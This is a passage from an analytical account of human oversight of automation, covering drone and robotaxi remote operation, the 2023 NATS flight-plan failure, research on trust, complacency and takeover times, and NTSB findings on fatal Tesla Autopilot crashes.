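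He then shut down the ground data terminal, which sent his commands to the aircraft, because he had misread the fault. This should have started the lost-link procedure, in which the Predator climbs to 15,000 feet by itself and flies a set course until contact returns. But the procedure needed a working engine, and without the link the pilot could no longer reopen the fuel valve.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor. Customs and Border Protection had approved him to fly only with his instructor in the control station, but the instructor was in another building. The board listed repeated, unresolved console lockups as a contributing factor. That ordering is hard on the pilot, because only a checklist kept a camera setting from shutting down the engine. A console that could not take control with its lever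 at cutoff would have been a more reliable safeguard.

On June 13, 2018, a British Army Watchkeeper, a surveillance drone that lands itself, touched down too far along the runway at Aberporth in Wales. Its computer did not register the landing. Near the end of the runway, the software aborted the landing, and the drone climbed away. The pilot cut the engine 12 meters above the ground, and the drone glided across a road into a tree.

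Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (2019) reports the official finding that the drone would have completed its automatic go-around and could have tried to land again. The article says this would have happened if the crew had taken control, which must be a slip, since the crew did take control and that ended the flight.

The crew had some reason to distrust the landing software. In 2014 another Watchkeeper's computer had made the opposite error, registering a landing while the drone was still on final approach, and the drone pitched into the ground, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. After two more crashes in 2017, Richard Felton, a former head of the UK's Defence Safety Authority, criticized both the manufacturer, Thales, and the Ministry of Defence for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works", Janes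 reported. He also thought the system was too complex for the people flying it, and a pilot with a few seconds to decide was unlikely to understand it better than Thales did.

### Dividing one person's attention

These crews had only one aircraft each. If a person supervises *n* vehicles and divides an hour evenly among them, each vehicle gets 60/*n* minutes. The gap between looks at the same vehicle matters even more. If each look lasts 30 seconds, which is a short time to find out where a vehicle is and what it is about to do, that gap is (*n* − 1) × 30 seconds.

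| Vehicles per person | Attention per vehicle in an hour | Gap between 30-second looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 min | None |
| 2 | 30 min | 30 s |
| 5 | 12 min | 2 min |
| 10 | 6 min | 4 min 30 s |
| 43 | 1 min 24 s | 21 min |

The last row uses figures from Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. By December the fleet had grown to 4,000, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. If the number of agents had stayed the same, each car would get about a minute of an agent's time per hour.

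Nobody could monitor traffic like this, and Waymo does not ask its agents to. They wait for a car to send a request, answer it and return to a common pool. This makes the number of cars per agent manageable, but the car has to detect its own difficulties, and it may never send a request if its software misjudges a scene with full confidence.

Averages also don't show whether requests come in bunches. Seventy agents may be enough when requests arrive at random, but a flood or traffic-light failure could make hundreds of cars request help within minutes. The cars at the back of the queue would then have to wait or handle the situation without help.

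### What remote assistants see and may do

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies how their remote staff work. The letters from Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and the other six describe a job much narrower than driving. The table combines these letters with delay figures that the companies later gave Markey's office, which published them in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

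| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice when a truck requests it | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one the car proposes | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Review the car's planned path | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car, and as a last resort drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
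| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; in rare cases move a stopped car at 2 mph | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from the Philippines |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | At worst 333 ms |

The information staff receive also varies by company. Motional's agents get the exterior cameras and sensors but nothing from inside the cabin. Waymo's agents often get a specific question, which may be as simple as whether the cabin is clean. Zoox's agents see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and they also see the car's planned action. The Thai captain at Melbourne had no such display of his aircraft's next action.

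Some agents also handle emergencies. After a Waymo car braked but still hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, the NTSB reported. The student had minor injuries.

Markey's office treats delay as a serious danger and cites research that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. That is a good argument against steering a car from another continent, but a weaker one against giving it advice, because the person takes much longer to answer than the signal takes to travel. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that the car keeps driving itself in the meantime, so the extra tenth of a second from the Philippines makes little difference.

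A wrong answer from a remote operator is a bigger problem than a slow one. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. There was no crash.

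Markey's office suggested that a slow connection might have given the agent outdated information. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the car was standing still and the agent was in the United States. The preliminary report includes the question and the answer but not what was on the agent's screen, so it is impossible to tell whether the agent was careless or had a poor view.

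The incident exposes a weakness in the companies' main safeguard, the car's ability to reject bad advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. That car could check the suggestion against its sensor data. In Austin, the car presumably sent the question because its software could not settle the matter, so it had little to check the answer against. It had correctly stopped, then drove on because a human gave it a wrong one-word answer.

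Tesla gives its remote staff more power, letting them take direct control of a car that is stopped or moving at up to 2 mph, if the car's software grants access, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* relays an analysis by the news site Electrek of Tesla's reports to the federal road safety agency. The analysis found five collisions after a remote operator had taken over. The cars hit a parked SUV, a dumpster, a tree stump, a metal fence and a construction barrier, and no reported speed was above 9 mph.

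All five collisions were with stationary objects, which fits the idea that remote drivers have trouble judging distances through cameras. But these drivers took over only when a car was already stuck, often in a tight spot, where a person at the wheel might also have scraped something. Two of the collisions had happened by the time of Tesla's March 2026 letter, which left out Markey's question about crashes in which remote staff had played a part.

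Motional answered that question and reported no such crash or near miss, but its cars in Las Vegas still had a person behind the wheel. It did not begin removing these people until December 2026.

All seven companies refused to say how often remote staff step in, but Waymo's other figures give a rough upper limit on the time its agents spend helping. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, during which the cars complete about 400,000 paid trips. That is at most 1 minute 46 seconds of human time per trip, including the time agents spend waiting for requests, so the cars are not driving under constant human guidance. Help could still be frequent, because if an answer takes ten seconds, agents would have time for about ten answers per trip. Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies.

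### The NATS failure of August 2023

Some ground operators supervise software rather than vehicles. Engineers at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, look after the software that shows controllers which aircraft are coming. On August 28, 2023, a public holiday at the height of the summer season, part of that software shut itself down. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by an outside panel, reconstructs what happened.

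At 8:32 a.m. the system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. To find the part of the route in UK airspace, it identified the entry point and then searched for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. The first two candidates were not in that plan because Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had added points to the route. The third candidate was Deauville in France, whose code, DVL, did appear in the original plan, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

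According to the software, the flight would now leave UK airspace long before entering it. The system disconnected itself to avoid passing corrupt data to controllers. A backup took over, processed the same plan with the same software, and disconnected too. This all took about 20 seconds. Controllers still had up to four hours of stored flight data, but staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the 700 to 800 usually processed in a busy period.

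There are always engineers on site, each covering 50 to 60 systems. One of them responded first and tried restarting the software at 8:59. A specialist on call at home joined remotely at 9:06, ran out of options and reached the site at 11:47 to attempt a full restart.

None of the restarts could work, because the trouble was in the data. The system that forwarded the flight plans removed one from the queue only after it had been processed, so the Paris flight was still first. Each time the engineers restored the connection, the same plan came through and shut the system down again.

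At 11:40, Gatwick Airport recorded that NATS had "confirmed that the fault had been identified". NATS did not call its most expert engineer until 11:53, and that engineer did not recognize the fault message in the log. Nobody on the line could interpret it until the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, joined a call at 12:39. By 12:58 the manufacturer was directing the work to isolate the plan, and automatic processing resumed at 2:27 p.m.

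The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and cost an estimated £75 million to £100 million. The panel found no reported safety incidents. Frequentis Comsoft estimated that it had found the solution within 30 minutes of being contacted. Most of the delay before that came from working through the support levels in order, on a day when the specialist was at home. The panel also criticized the lack of a single person in charge and of clear documents on how the systems connected.

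A better message would also have helped. NATS defended the shutdown by saying that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty. That is a fair reason to stop processing, but it does not excuse a message that the company's own expert could not read. The software had already detected that one flight's exit came before its entry. If it had displayed this in plain words with the flight's number, the engineers would probably have looked at the queue much sooner. NATS had specified that the system must handle duplicate codes, but the manufacturer missed the requirement when it wrote the software.

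### Trust contours

Unlike the engineers that morning, air traffic controllers learn their tools' faults through daily use. In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) describe observing controllers in two UK operations rooms and in training simulators, and talking with 12 of them and with instructors. Some of the controllers' tools predict when two aircraft will come too close to each other, but they also give false warnings.

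One controller recalled that at least half of the conflicts a tool flagged were not real, and that the skill lay in "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another considered 90% of a tool's output "spot on" but had learned to be careful in situations where its output had been misleading before.

Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge "trust contours". A controller knows where a tool is dependable and where it needs checking, rather than trusting or distrusting it as a whole. This is a detailed form of calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what a system can do in the current conditions. It lets controllers work safely with imperfect tools, provided that the faults follow a pattern they can recognize.

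Much of this knowledge passes between colleagues. Controllers work in fixed shift groups called watches, whose members exchange tips, and different watches use the same equipment in different ways. The study did not test whose contours were right. A controller who had wrongly learned to dismiss a certain kind of alert might describe the habit as confidently as one who had learned correctly. NATS is also a partner in the project that produced the study and is developing AI agents for air traffic control.

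Procter and Rouncefield want such agents to explain their behavior so that controllers can learn what they can and cannot do, an idea that other researchers have tested in experiments with controllers and drone operators. Operators also need repetition and feedback to learn this. A remote assistant who answers one car's question and moves on to another may not find out what happened next, although Waymo reviews samples of its assistants' work with them. Operators have no earlier cases of the rarest faults to learn from. The NATS system had successfully processed more than 15 million flight plans before this combination first occurred.

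## How trust comes to exceed understanding, and how little time is left to take over

Air traffic controllers learn the faults of a conflict alert tool by seeing it fail often. A driver whose car has kept its lane for a year may never have seen it fail. The driver may well trust the system more than the controllers trust theirs, but with less information, because a run of successes doesn't reveal the conditions in which a system fails. If the car fails at highway speed, the driver has a few seconds to work out what is happening and respond.

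### Trust as a substitute for understanding

*Trust in automation*, a widely cited 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Lee and See distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is what the person does. Trust guides reliance most when a machine is too complicated to understand fully, so almost everyone who uses an autopilot trusts it more than they understand it. This becomes dangerous when their trust also exceeds what the machine can do.

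According to Lee and See, people base their trust on three kinds of information: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). For example, if a car steers itself by following painted lane lines, a driver who knows only its performance knows that it has handled the commute every day since spring. A driver who also knows the process can guess that worn paint will cause trouble, and one who knows the designers meant the system for highways won't switch it on in a town.

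Lee and See cite a study of workers adapting to new technology. The workers' trust came first from trial and error, then from understanding how the technology operated, and finally from faith. A driver can easily skip the second stage, because the car works just as well for someone who doesn't understand it.

Drivers can also guess wrong about what they don't understand about the automation. In some cars, the automation stays on when the driver makes a small steering correction within the lane, and in others it switches off. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, reports that most drivers believe theirs stays on, whether or not it does. A driver who is wrong about this could nudge the wheel to avoid a pothole and not realize that the car has stopped steering.

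Lee and See call trust overtrust when it exceeds a system's abilities, distrust when it falls short of them, and calibrated when it matches them. They also consider how specific trust is to the situation. Someone who trusts a car equally on an empty interstate and in a construction zone may trust it the right amount on average, but too little on the interstate and too much in the construction zone. The controllers' "trust contours" are highly specific, but they took years of visible errors to form, and a good driver assistance system makes very few visible errors.

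### What long success does to the person watching

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described how this problem affects operators in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), before ordinary cars had such systems. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, where computers had taken over routine control and people stayed on to handle anything abnormal. Its central irony is that designers who consider operators unreliable still leave them the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest.

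Operators' manual control skills fade without use. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few well-timed actions, but after months of watching, may overshoot and have to correct, as a beginner does. A takeover usually happens because something is wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual at that point.

Knowledge of the current situation fades too. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once has no time for this and decides on minimal information.

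Bainbridge's argument about monitoring is her most damaging to the idea of a human safety net. She cites laboratory research in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, Bainbridge says the person monitoring it has "an impossible task", since they have no good standard for judging its decisions.

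The half-hour figure does not apply directly to drivers, because a road offers much more to look at than a laboratory dial. But drivers mostly see traffic that the car is handling correctly, and failures of the automation may be months apart.

Too much trust can lead to complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, or to automation bias, which means using the system's output in place of one's own search for evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices. Complacency therefore looks more like a way of dividing limited attention than like laziness, and it works well until the neglected system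 fails.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, uses a system's first failure after a long reliable period to distinguish automation bias from complacency. Wrong advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. In a car, wrong advice might be a display that shows the normal speed limit in a construction zone. Missing advice might be the lack of a warning as the car approaches a stopped truck, which leads the driver to assume the road is clear. A partially automated car gives little advice of any kind, so missing advice is probably the greater danger.

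### What 20,000 clean miles can prove

A driver who has gone 20,000 miles without a failure has some evidence that the system is reliable, and the amount of evidence is easy to calculate. Suppose the system fails with probability *p* in each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance of *n* miles without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. Then e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* ≈ 3, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

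For 20,000 miles, the bound is 3/20,000, or one failure every 6,700 miles. The driver cannot rule out that the system fails two or three times a year in ordinary use. The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may be far lower. But even if the car fails once every 20,000 miles on average, 37% of drivers will cover that distance without a failure. They will have the same record as people whose cars are much safer, and they will probably recommend the system to their friends.

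The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration puts US road deaths at slightly more than one per 100 million vehicle miles. If a car fails every 6,700 miles, it fails about 15,000 times over that distance. To keep deaths at roughly the national rate, only about one of those failures can be fatal, so the driver, the car's other safety features and luck must together prevent a death in all the others.

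Nobody could establish such a low death rate from personal experience. By the rule of three, that would take 300 million miles without a death, or 15,000 years of driving 20,000 miles a year. Even large fleets have this problem. IIHS president David Harkey says in WTOP's *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026) that autonomous vehicles have not driven enough miles for broad conclusions about their safety, and that collecting enough data could take several more years.

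The calculation also overstates how much a driver can learn from experience, for three reasons. It treats all miles as alike, although a driver learns little about how the system handles snow from 20,000 miles of dry highway. It treats the system as unchanging, although a software update can change how it behaves overnight. It also counts only the failures that the driver noticed, so someone looking at a phone while the car drifts over a line and back will count that mile as free of failures.

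The same arithmetic shows why inattention rarely has consequences. A five-second look away at 70 mph covers about a tenth of a mile, so with one failure every 20,000 miles, about one look in 200,000 will coincide with a failure. Because nearly every look away is harmless, the driver comes to believe that looking away is safe. But a driver who looks away for a quarter of the trip will miss the start of about a quarter of the failures.

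### How attention changes over a month

In two studies, IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed drivers who each used partial automation for a month. For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent a 2017 Volvo S90 to 29 people in the Boston area and filmed them. The car's Pilot Assist steers and controls speed but requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Volvo dealers updated its software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. They measured the share of time drivers spent on "visual-manual" activities, such as using a phone, eating or grooming, while driving faster than 25 mph on highways.

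| Group | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| After the first update (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

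The first two rows look like complacency developing within a month. At first, these drivers were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. For drivers who had the first update, the odds of distraction with Pilot Assist were 4.4 times as high in the second half of the month as in the first (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 15.8). For drivers before the updates, the odds were 3.3 times as high, but the interval, 0.96 to 11.2, includes no change.

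The intervals are wide because the ten drivers in the middle row used Pilot Assist for a total of only about 36 minutes of highway driving in the last two weeks. With so little driving to measure, one driver eating a long meal at the wheel could change that percentage a great deal.

The drivers who came after both updates provide much more data. Unlike the earlier drivers, they were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the start. In the first two weeks, their odds of distraction were 2.25 times as high as in manual driving (interval 1.10 to 4.58). In the last two weeks the ratio was 1.34, and the interval again included 1, or no difference. The software is only one possible reason for the high level of distraction. The researchers recruited these drivers for their highway mileage and stressed the benefits of the automation in their training, whereas the earlier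 drivers heard more about its limits. The training may have raised the later drivers' trust before they had any experience with the system.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) summarizes the result as more distraction with Pilot Assist in all three groups. That is a fair warning but too simple, since two of the groups began with less distraction. The recordings also date from 2016 to 2019. Drivers chose when to switch the system on, and some may have done so because they wanted to eat or make a call. Holding a phone counted as distraction even if the driver's eyes were on the road.

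The other study in the same IIHS article followed 14 first-time users of partial automation for a month as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. At that time, Tesla's Autopilot checked attention only by sensing turning force on the steering wheel. In about 12,000 miles with the system on, the drivers triggered 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. In about half of those cases, they had at least one hand on the wheel but were not moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

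Drivers soon learned how to satisfy the system. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of reminders that escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%. Drivers responded faster, usually with a small tug on the wheel, and took their hands off again sooner. They also looked away from the road and did other things more often in the seconds around each alert. A few drivers were much worse than the rest, and one accounted for 12 of the 16 times the system locked someone out.

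These drivers could predict very accurately when the car would warn them, but that has little to do with when it would fail to detect a stopped truck. Newer driver monitoring systems use cameras to track the driver's eyes or head, so tugging on the wheel is less likely to fool them.

Researchers disagree about whether hands-free systems make attention worse. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites studies in which drivers using these systems spread their gaze more widely, looked less at the center of the road and glanced less often at safety-critical areas. *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI* describes a project funded by the German car industry's association, which found that driving hands-off did not impair visual attention. Both findings could be right, because the German project compared hands-off with hands-on systems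 and so can't rule out that drivers watch the road less with either kind than when they steer the car themselves.

*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, supports that possibility. Participants looked at a tablet significantly more often under automation than in manual driving, and even more often while control was passing between car and driver, when they also had to assess the road.

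Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, told a hearing on two fatal crashes with Ford's hands-free system that such systems are mainly a convenience and don't improve safety. Her reason, reported in WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*, is that people using them are much more likely to focus on phones and screens. Harkey also worries about distraction, but he told WTOP that partial automation can have a safety benefit. The IIHS experiments can't settle whether it does, because they measured attention and not crashes.

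### From noticing to acting

Suppose a partially automated car is following a van on a highway. The van changes lanes and reveals a stopped truck, and the car does not brake. The driver has to complete four steps.

*Noticing* comes first, and a Level 2 car may give no warning to help. *Understanding* means seeing that the truck is stationary and that the car isn't slowing down. *Deciding* means choosing between braking and steering, which depends on the traffic alongside. *Acting* means getting hands and feet to the controls and using them. The steps overlap, and most researchers time the whole sequence, from the warning or hazard to the driver's first intervention, and call this the takeover time.

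*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of measured take-over times. It combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 average times for different experimental conditions. These averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

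Several of the findings can be matched to a step:

| Step | Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The car issues a takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Noticing | The request uses sound, compared with a visual request only | −1.41 s |
| Understanding and deciding | There is other traffic, compared with none | +0.49 s |
| Acting | The driver is holding a device | +1.33 s |
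| All steps | The driver takes over for the second time | −1.00 s |

The evidence for the effects of sound and of traffic comes from only a few studies. The effect of a handheld device is better supported, because it appeared in all three of Zhang and colleagues' analyses. They cite a separate experiment in which moving the arms back to the driving position took longer than perceiving the request and thinking about it, so holding a phone delays the driver even after he or she has looked up.

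Many experiments put the same person through several takeovers, and people were about a second faster the second time. The average takeover time may therefore understate how long a driver needs on the road, where the first serious failure may be the only one they ever face.

Urgency also had a large effect on takeover time, which averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in relaxed ones, mostly because people with more time use it to check mirrors or adjust their seat. In some studies, drivers with little time reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Automation may also have made their driving worse. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites an experiment in which drivers who took over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle swerved farther and came closer to a collision than drivers who had been steering all along.

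The average takeover time was 2.14 seconds for partial automation (Level 2) and 2.80 seconds for higher levels. The shorter time fits the rule that Level 2 drivers must watch the road, though participants in an experiment probably obey that rule better than commuters do. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and the averages leave out people who never reacted, since they had no takeover time.

Drivers have taken over faster in real cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) calculates an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Those drivers were probably trained testers who expected trouble, so the figure is closer to a best case than to what an ordinary owner would manage. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, which suggests they differed in their drivers, their situations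 or what they counted as a takeover.

Liang and colleagues stress that average takeover times hide a long tail of slow drivers. They propose looking at the "takeover buffer", the time available minus the time the driver needs. With seven seconds available, a driver who takes 2.7 has 4.3 to spare, while one who takes eight is a second too late. Reviews that Zhang and colleagues cite considered less than seven seconds too little for a fully distracted driver and ten seconds about adequate. Warning much earlier adds little safety, according to Liang and colleagues, and drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

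Even a long time buffer covers only the driver's first response. Liang and colleagues count a takeover as complete when the driver has turned the steering wheel by more than two degrees or moved the brake pedal by more than 10%. Neither action shows that the driver has understood the problem. Boeing's assumption about how fast pilots would react to MCAS had the same weakness, because how long people take to respond to a fault they have recognized is a poor guide to how long they take to recognize it.

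### Stopping from 70 mph

At 70 mph a car covers 31.3 meters per second. If the driver takes 2.72 seconds to take over, the car travels 85 meters in that time. Braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, adds *v*²/2*a* = 31.3²/14, or about 70 meters, for a total stopping distance of about 155 meters.

The table repeats the calculation for other measured averages. The last column gives the car's speed on reaching a stopped truck that was 120 meters away when the clock started.

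| Takeover time | Source of the average | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop | Speed at 120 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s | Manufacturers' reports | 36 m | 106 m | Stopped |
| 2.14 s | Partial automation | 67 m | 137 m | 34 mph |
| 2.72 s | All conditions | 85 m | 155 m | 50 mph |
| 3.61 s | Driver holding a device | 113 m | 183 m | 66 mph |

The drivers' times in the second and fourth rows each differ from the time in the third by less than a second and a half, but the consequences are very different. The driver with the shortest time stops 14 meters short of the truck, while the one holding a device hits it having barely slowed down.

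These distances are somewhat optimistic. They are based on full braking from the moment the driver first responds, but drivers need time to press the pedal down. They are also measured from when the hazard appears, and a driver who is reading a message may not look up for another two seconds, which adds 63 meters. However, a driver may be able to steer around the truck, and automatic emergency braking may slow the car somewhat even when the driver does nothing.

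Bainbridge argued that a process that can fail within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Under this rule, a human can be the backup only for failures that develop slowly enough for the person to take over. Partial automation on a highway breaks the rule whenever the car misses an obstacle at close range, because it relies on the driver to handle a failure that leaves very little time to respond.

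### When the operator should leave it alone

Trusting automation less and stepping in more can also cause problems. Lee and See describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Bainbridge mentions a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

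The captain at Melbourne and the Watchkeeper pilot in Wales fit this pattern. Both had reasons for doubting the automation but would have done better to leave it on.

The more reliable the system, the more often a suspicious operator will be wrong. A hypothetical car handles 9,999 of every 10,000 situations correctly. Its driver catches 90% of its errors but also steps in needlessly once in every 1,000 situations the car would have handled. In 10,000 situations, the driver corrects an average of 0.9 errors and makes ten needless interventions, or about 11 for each useful one. That is worthwhile if a needless intervention is a light touch on the brake, but if it is an emergency stop in front of a truck or a swerve into the next lane, the driver may cause more crashes than they prevent.

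Generally trusting people aren't necessarily careless monitors. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, while low scorers detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. This was a single unexpected result, but it is a reason not to simply tell operators to be suspicious.

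The best evidence that automation can outperform the person it overrides comes from automatic emergency braking. Harkey calls it one of the most effective safety features, and Reagan and colleagues cite a series of studies in which cars with crash avoidance systems had significantly fewer or less serious crashes. Adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance, also has some good results. Drivers using it kept longer gaps and braked more gently. Emergency braking avoids much of the monitoring problem because the person drives and stays involved while the system monitors for the rare event. The system's performance at this task does not decline after half an hour.

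## Crashes with Tesla's driver assistance

Between 2016 and 2019, three Tesla drivers died in US crashes in which their cars' automatic emergency braking did not activate. The NTSB, which can recommend safety changes but not order them, reconstructed all three crashes largely from data stored in the cars.

All three men were using Autopilot, which combines two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control keeps a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Together they make a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road the whole time. The cars checked that the driver was paying attention only by measuring the turning force of his hands on the wheel.

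### Williston, 2016

On May 7, 2016, a 40-year-old man was driving a Model S across northern Florida. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes and detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds, or about 1% of that time. The display prompted him seven times to hold the wheel. Six times he responded only after a chime sounded, but always before the second, louder chime. Like the first-time users in the IIHS study, he seems to have learned how much the car would allow.

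Just under two minutes before the crash, the driver set the speed to 74 mph on a road with a 65 mph limit. He did not steer, brake or adjust Autopilot again. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes. Nothing in the car's records suggests that it detected the trailer, so it gave no warning and did not slow down. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof.

The road was straight, and the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other after the car came over a low crest. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also faulted a design that let the car driver disengage from driving for long periods. Investigators found no sign that he was using a phone or computer, but his phone and one laptop were too damaged for them to rule it out.

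The emergency braking had not malfunctioned, since Tesla had designed it to detect vehicles ahead in the same lane. None of the manufacturers regulators asked had designed their 2016 or earlier systems to brake for crossing traffic. The owner's manual said Autosteer was for limited-access roads, which vehicles enter and leave by ramps. This road had ordinary intersections, but Tesla's software classed it as "preferred" and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph.

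### Mountain View, 2018

The driver who died in Mountain View, California, on March 23, 2018, knew Autopilot well. He was a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple who watched videos about the system, and he knew that it steered wrongly at the place where he crashed.

On his way to work, he passed a point on Highway 101 where an exit lane splits off to the left. A widening triangle of pavement between the lanes, called a gore, leads to the end of a concrete barrier. His family and a friend told investigators that Autopilot had steered toward the gore many times. Four days before the crash, he texted the friend that it "almost led me to hit the median again this morning".

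The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) confirms this as far as the records allow. In 15 days of data, investigators found two mornings when Autosteer turned left near the gore. Both times the driver had his hands on the wheel and steered back within two seconds. A Tesla service center had the car for several days that month, but the complaint it recorded was about navigation and cruise control, and staff could not reproduce the problem.

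On the morning of the crash, the car's last ten seconds went as follows:

| Time before impact | Distance from the barrier | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 s | More than 560 ft | Followed another car at about 65 mph |
| 5.9 s | 560 ft | Steered left toward the gore, sensing no hands on the wheel |
| 3.9 s | 375 ft | Stopped detecting a car ahead and sped up from 62 mph toward the set speed of 75 |
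| 0 s | 0 ft | Hit the barrier at 71 mph |

Tesla's engineers thought that Autosteer had briefly lost track of the lane line or picked up a stronger line on the left. The line on the right side of the gore was badly worn. Once the car was inside the gore, it was no longer behind the vehicle it had been following, so the cruise control accelerated as it would on an open road. The collision warning did not sound because Tesla had designed it to recognize vehicles, not barriers.

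The driver neither braked nor steered. A strategy game was open on his phone, and the phone's data use was consistent with online play. The game had also been active during his commute on each of the four previous days, while Autopilot was on. His wife said he never played while driving, and the NTSB could not tell whether he was holding the phone.

Autopilot had warned the driver to hold the wheel earlier in the trip, but not in the last 15 minutes. It detected no hands on the wheel for 43% of the final minute. When following another car on a highway, it allowed three minutes without hands on the wheel before the first warning. At 65 mph, a car travels more than three miles in that time.

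He knew this fault as specifically as the air traffic controllers knew their alert tools, but that knowledge could protect him only if he looked up at the right moment every morning. The car probably passed the gore correctly on most days, although the investigators may have missed some errors. He had caught the mistake easily before and may have thought he always could. If he had reacted the same way on March 23, he would have had almost four seconds to get back into his lane.

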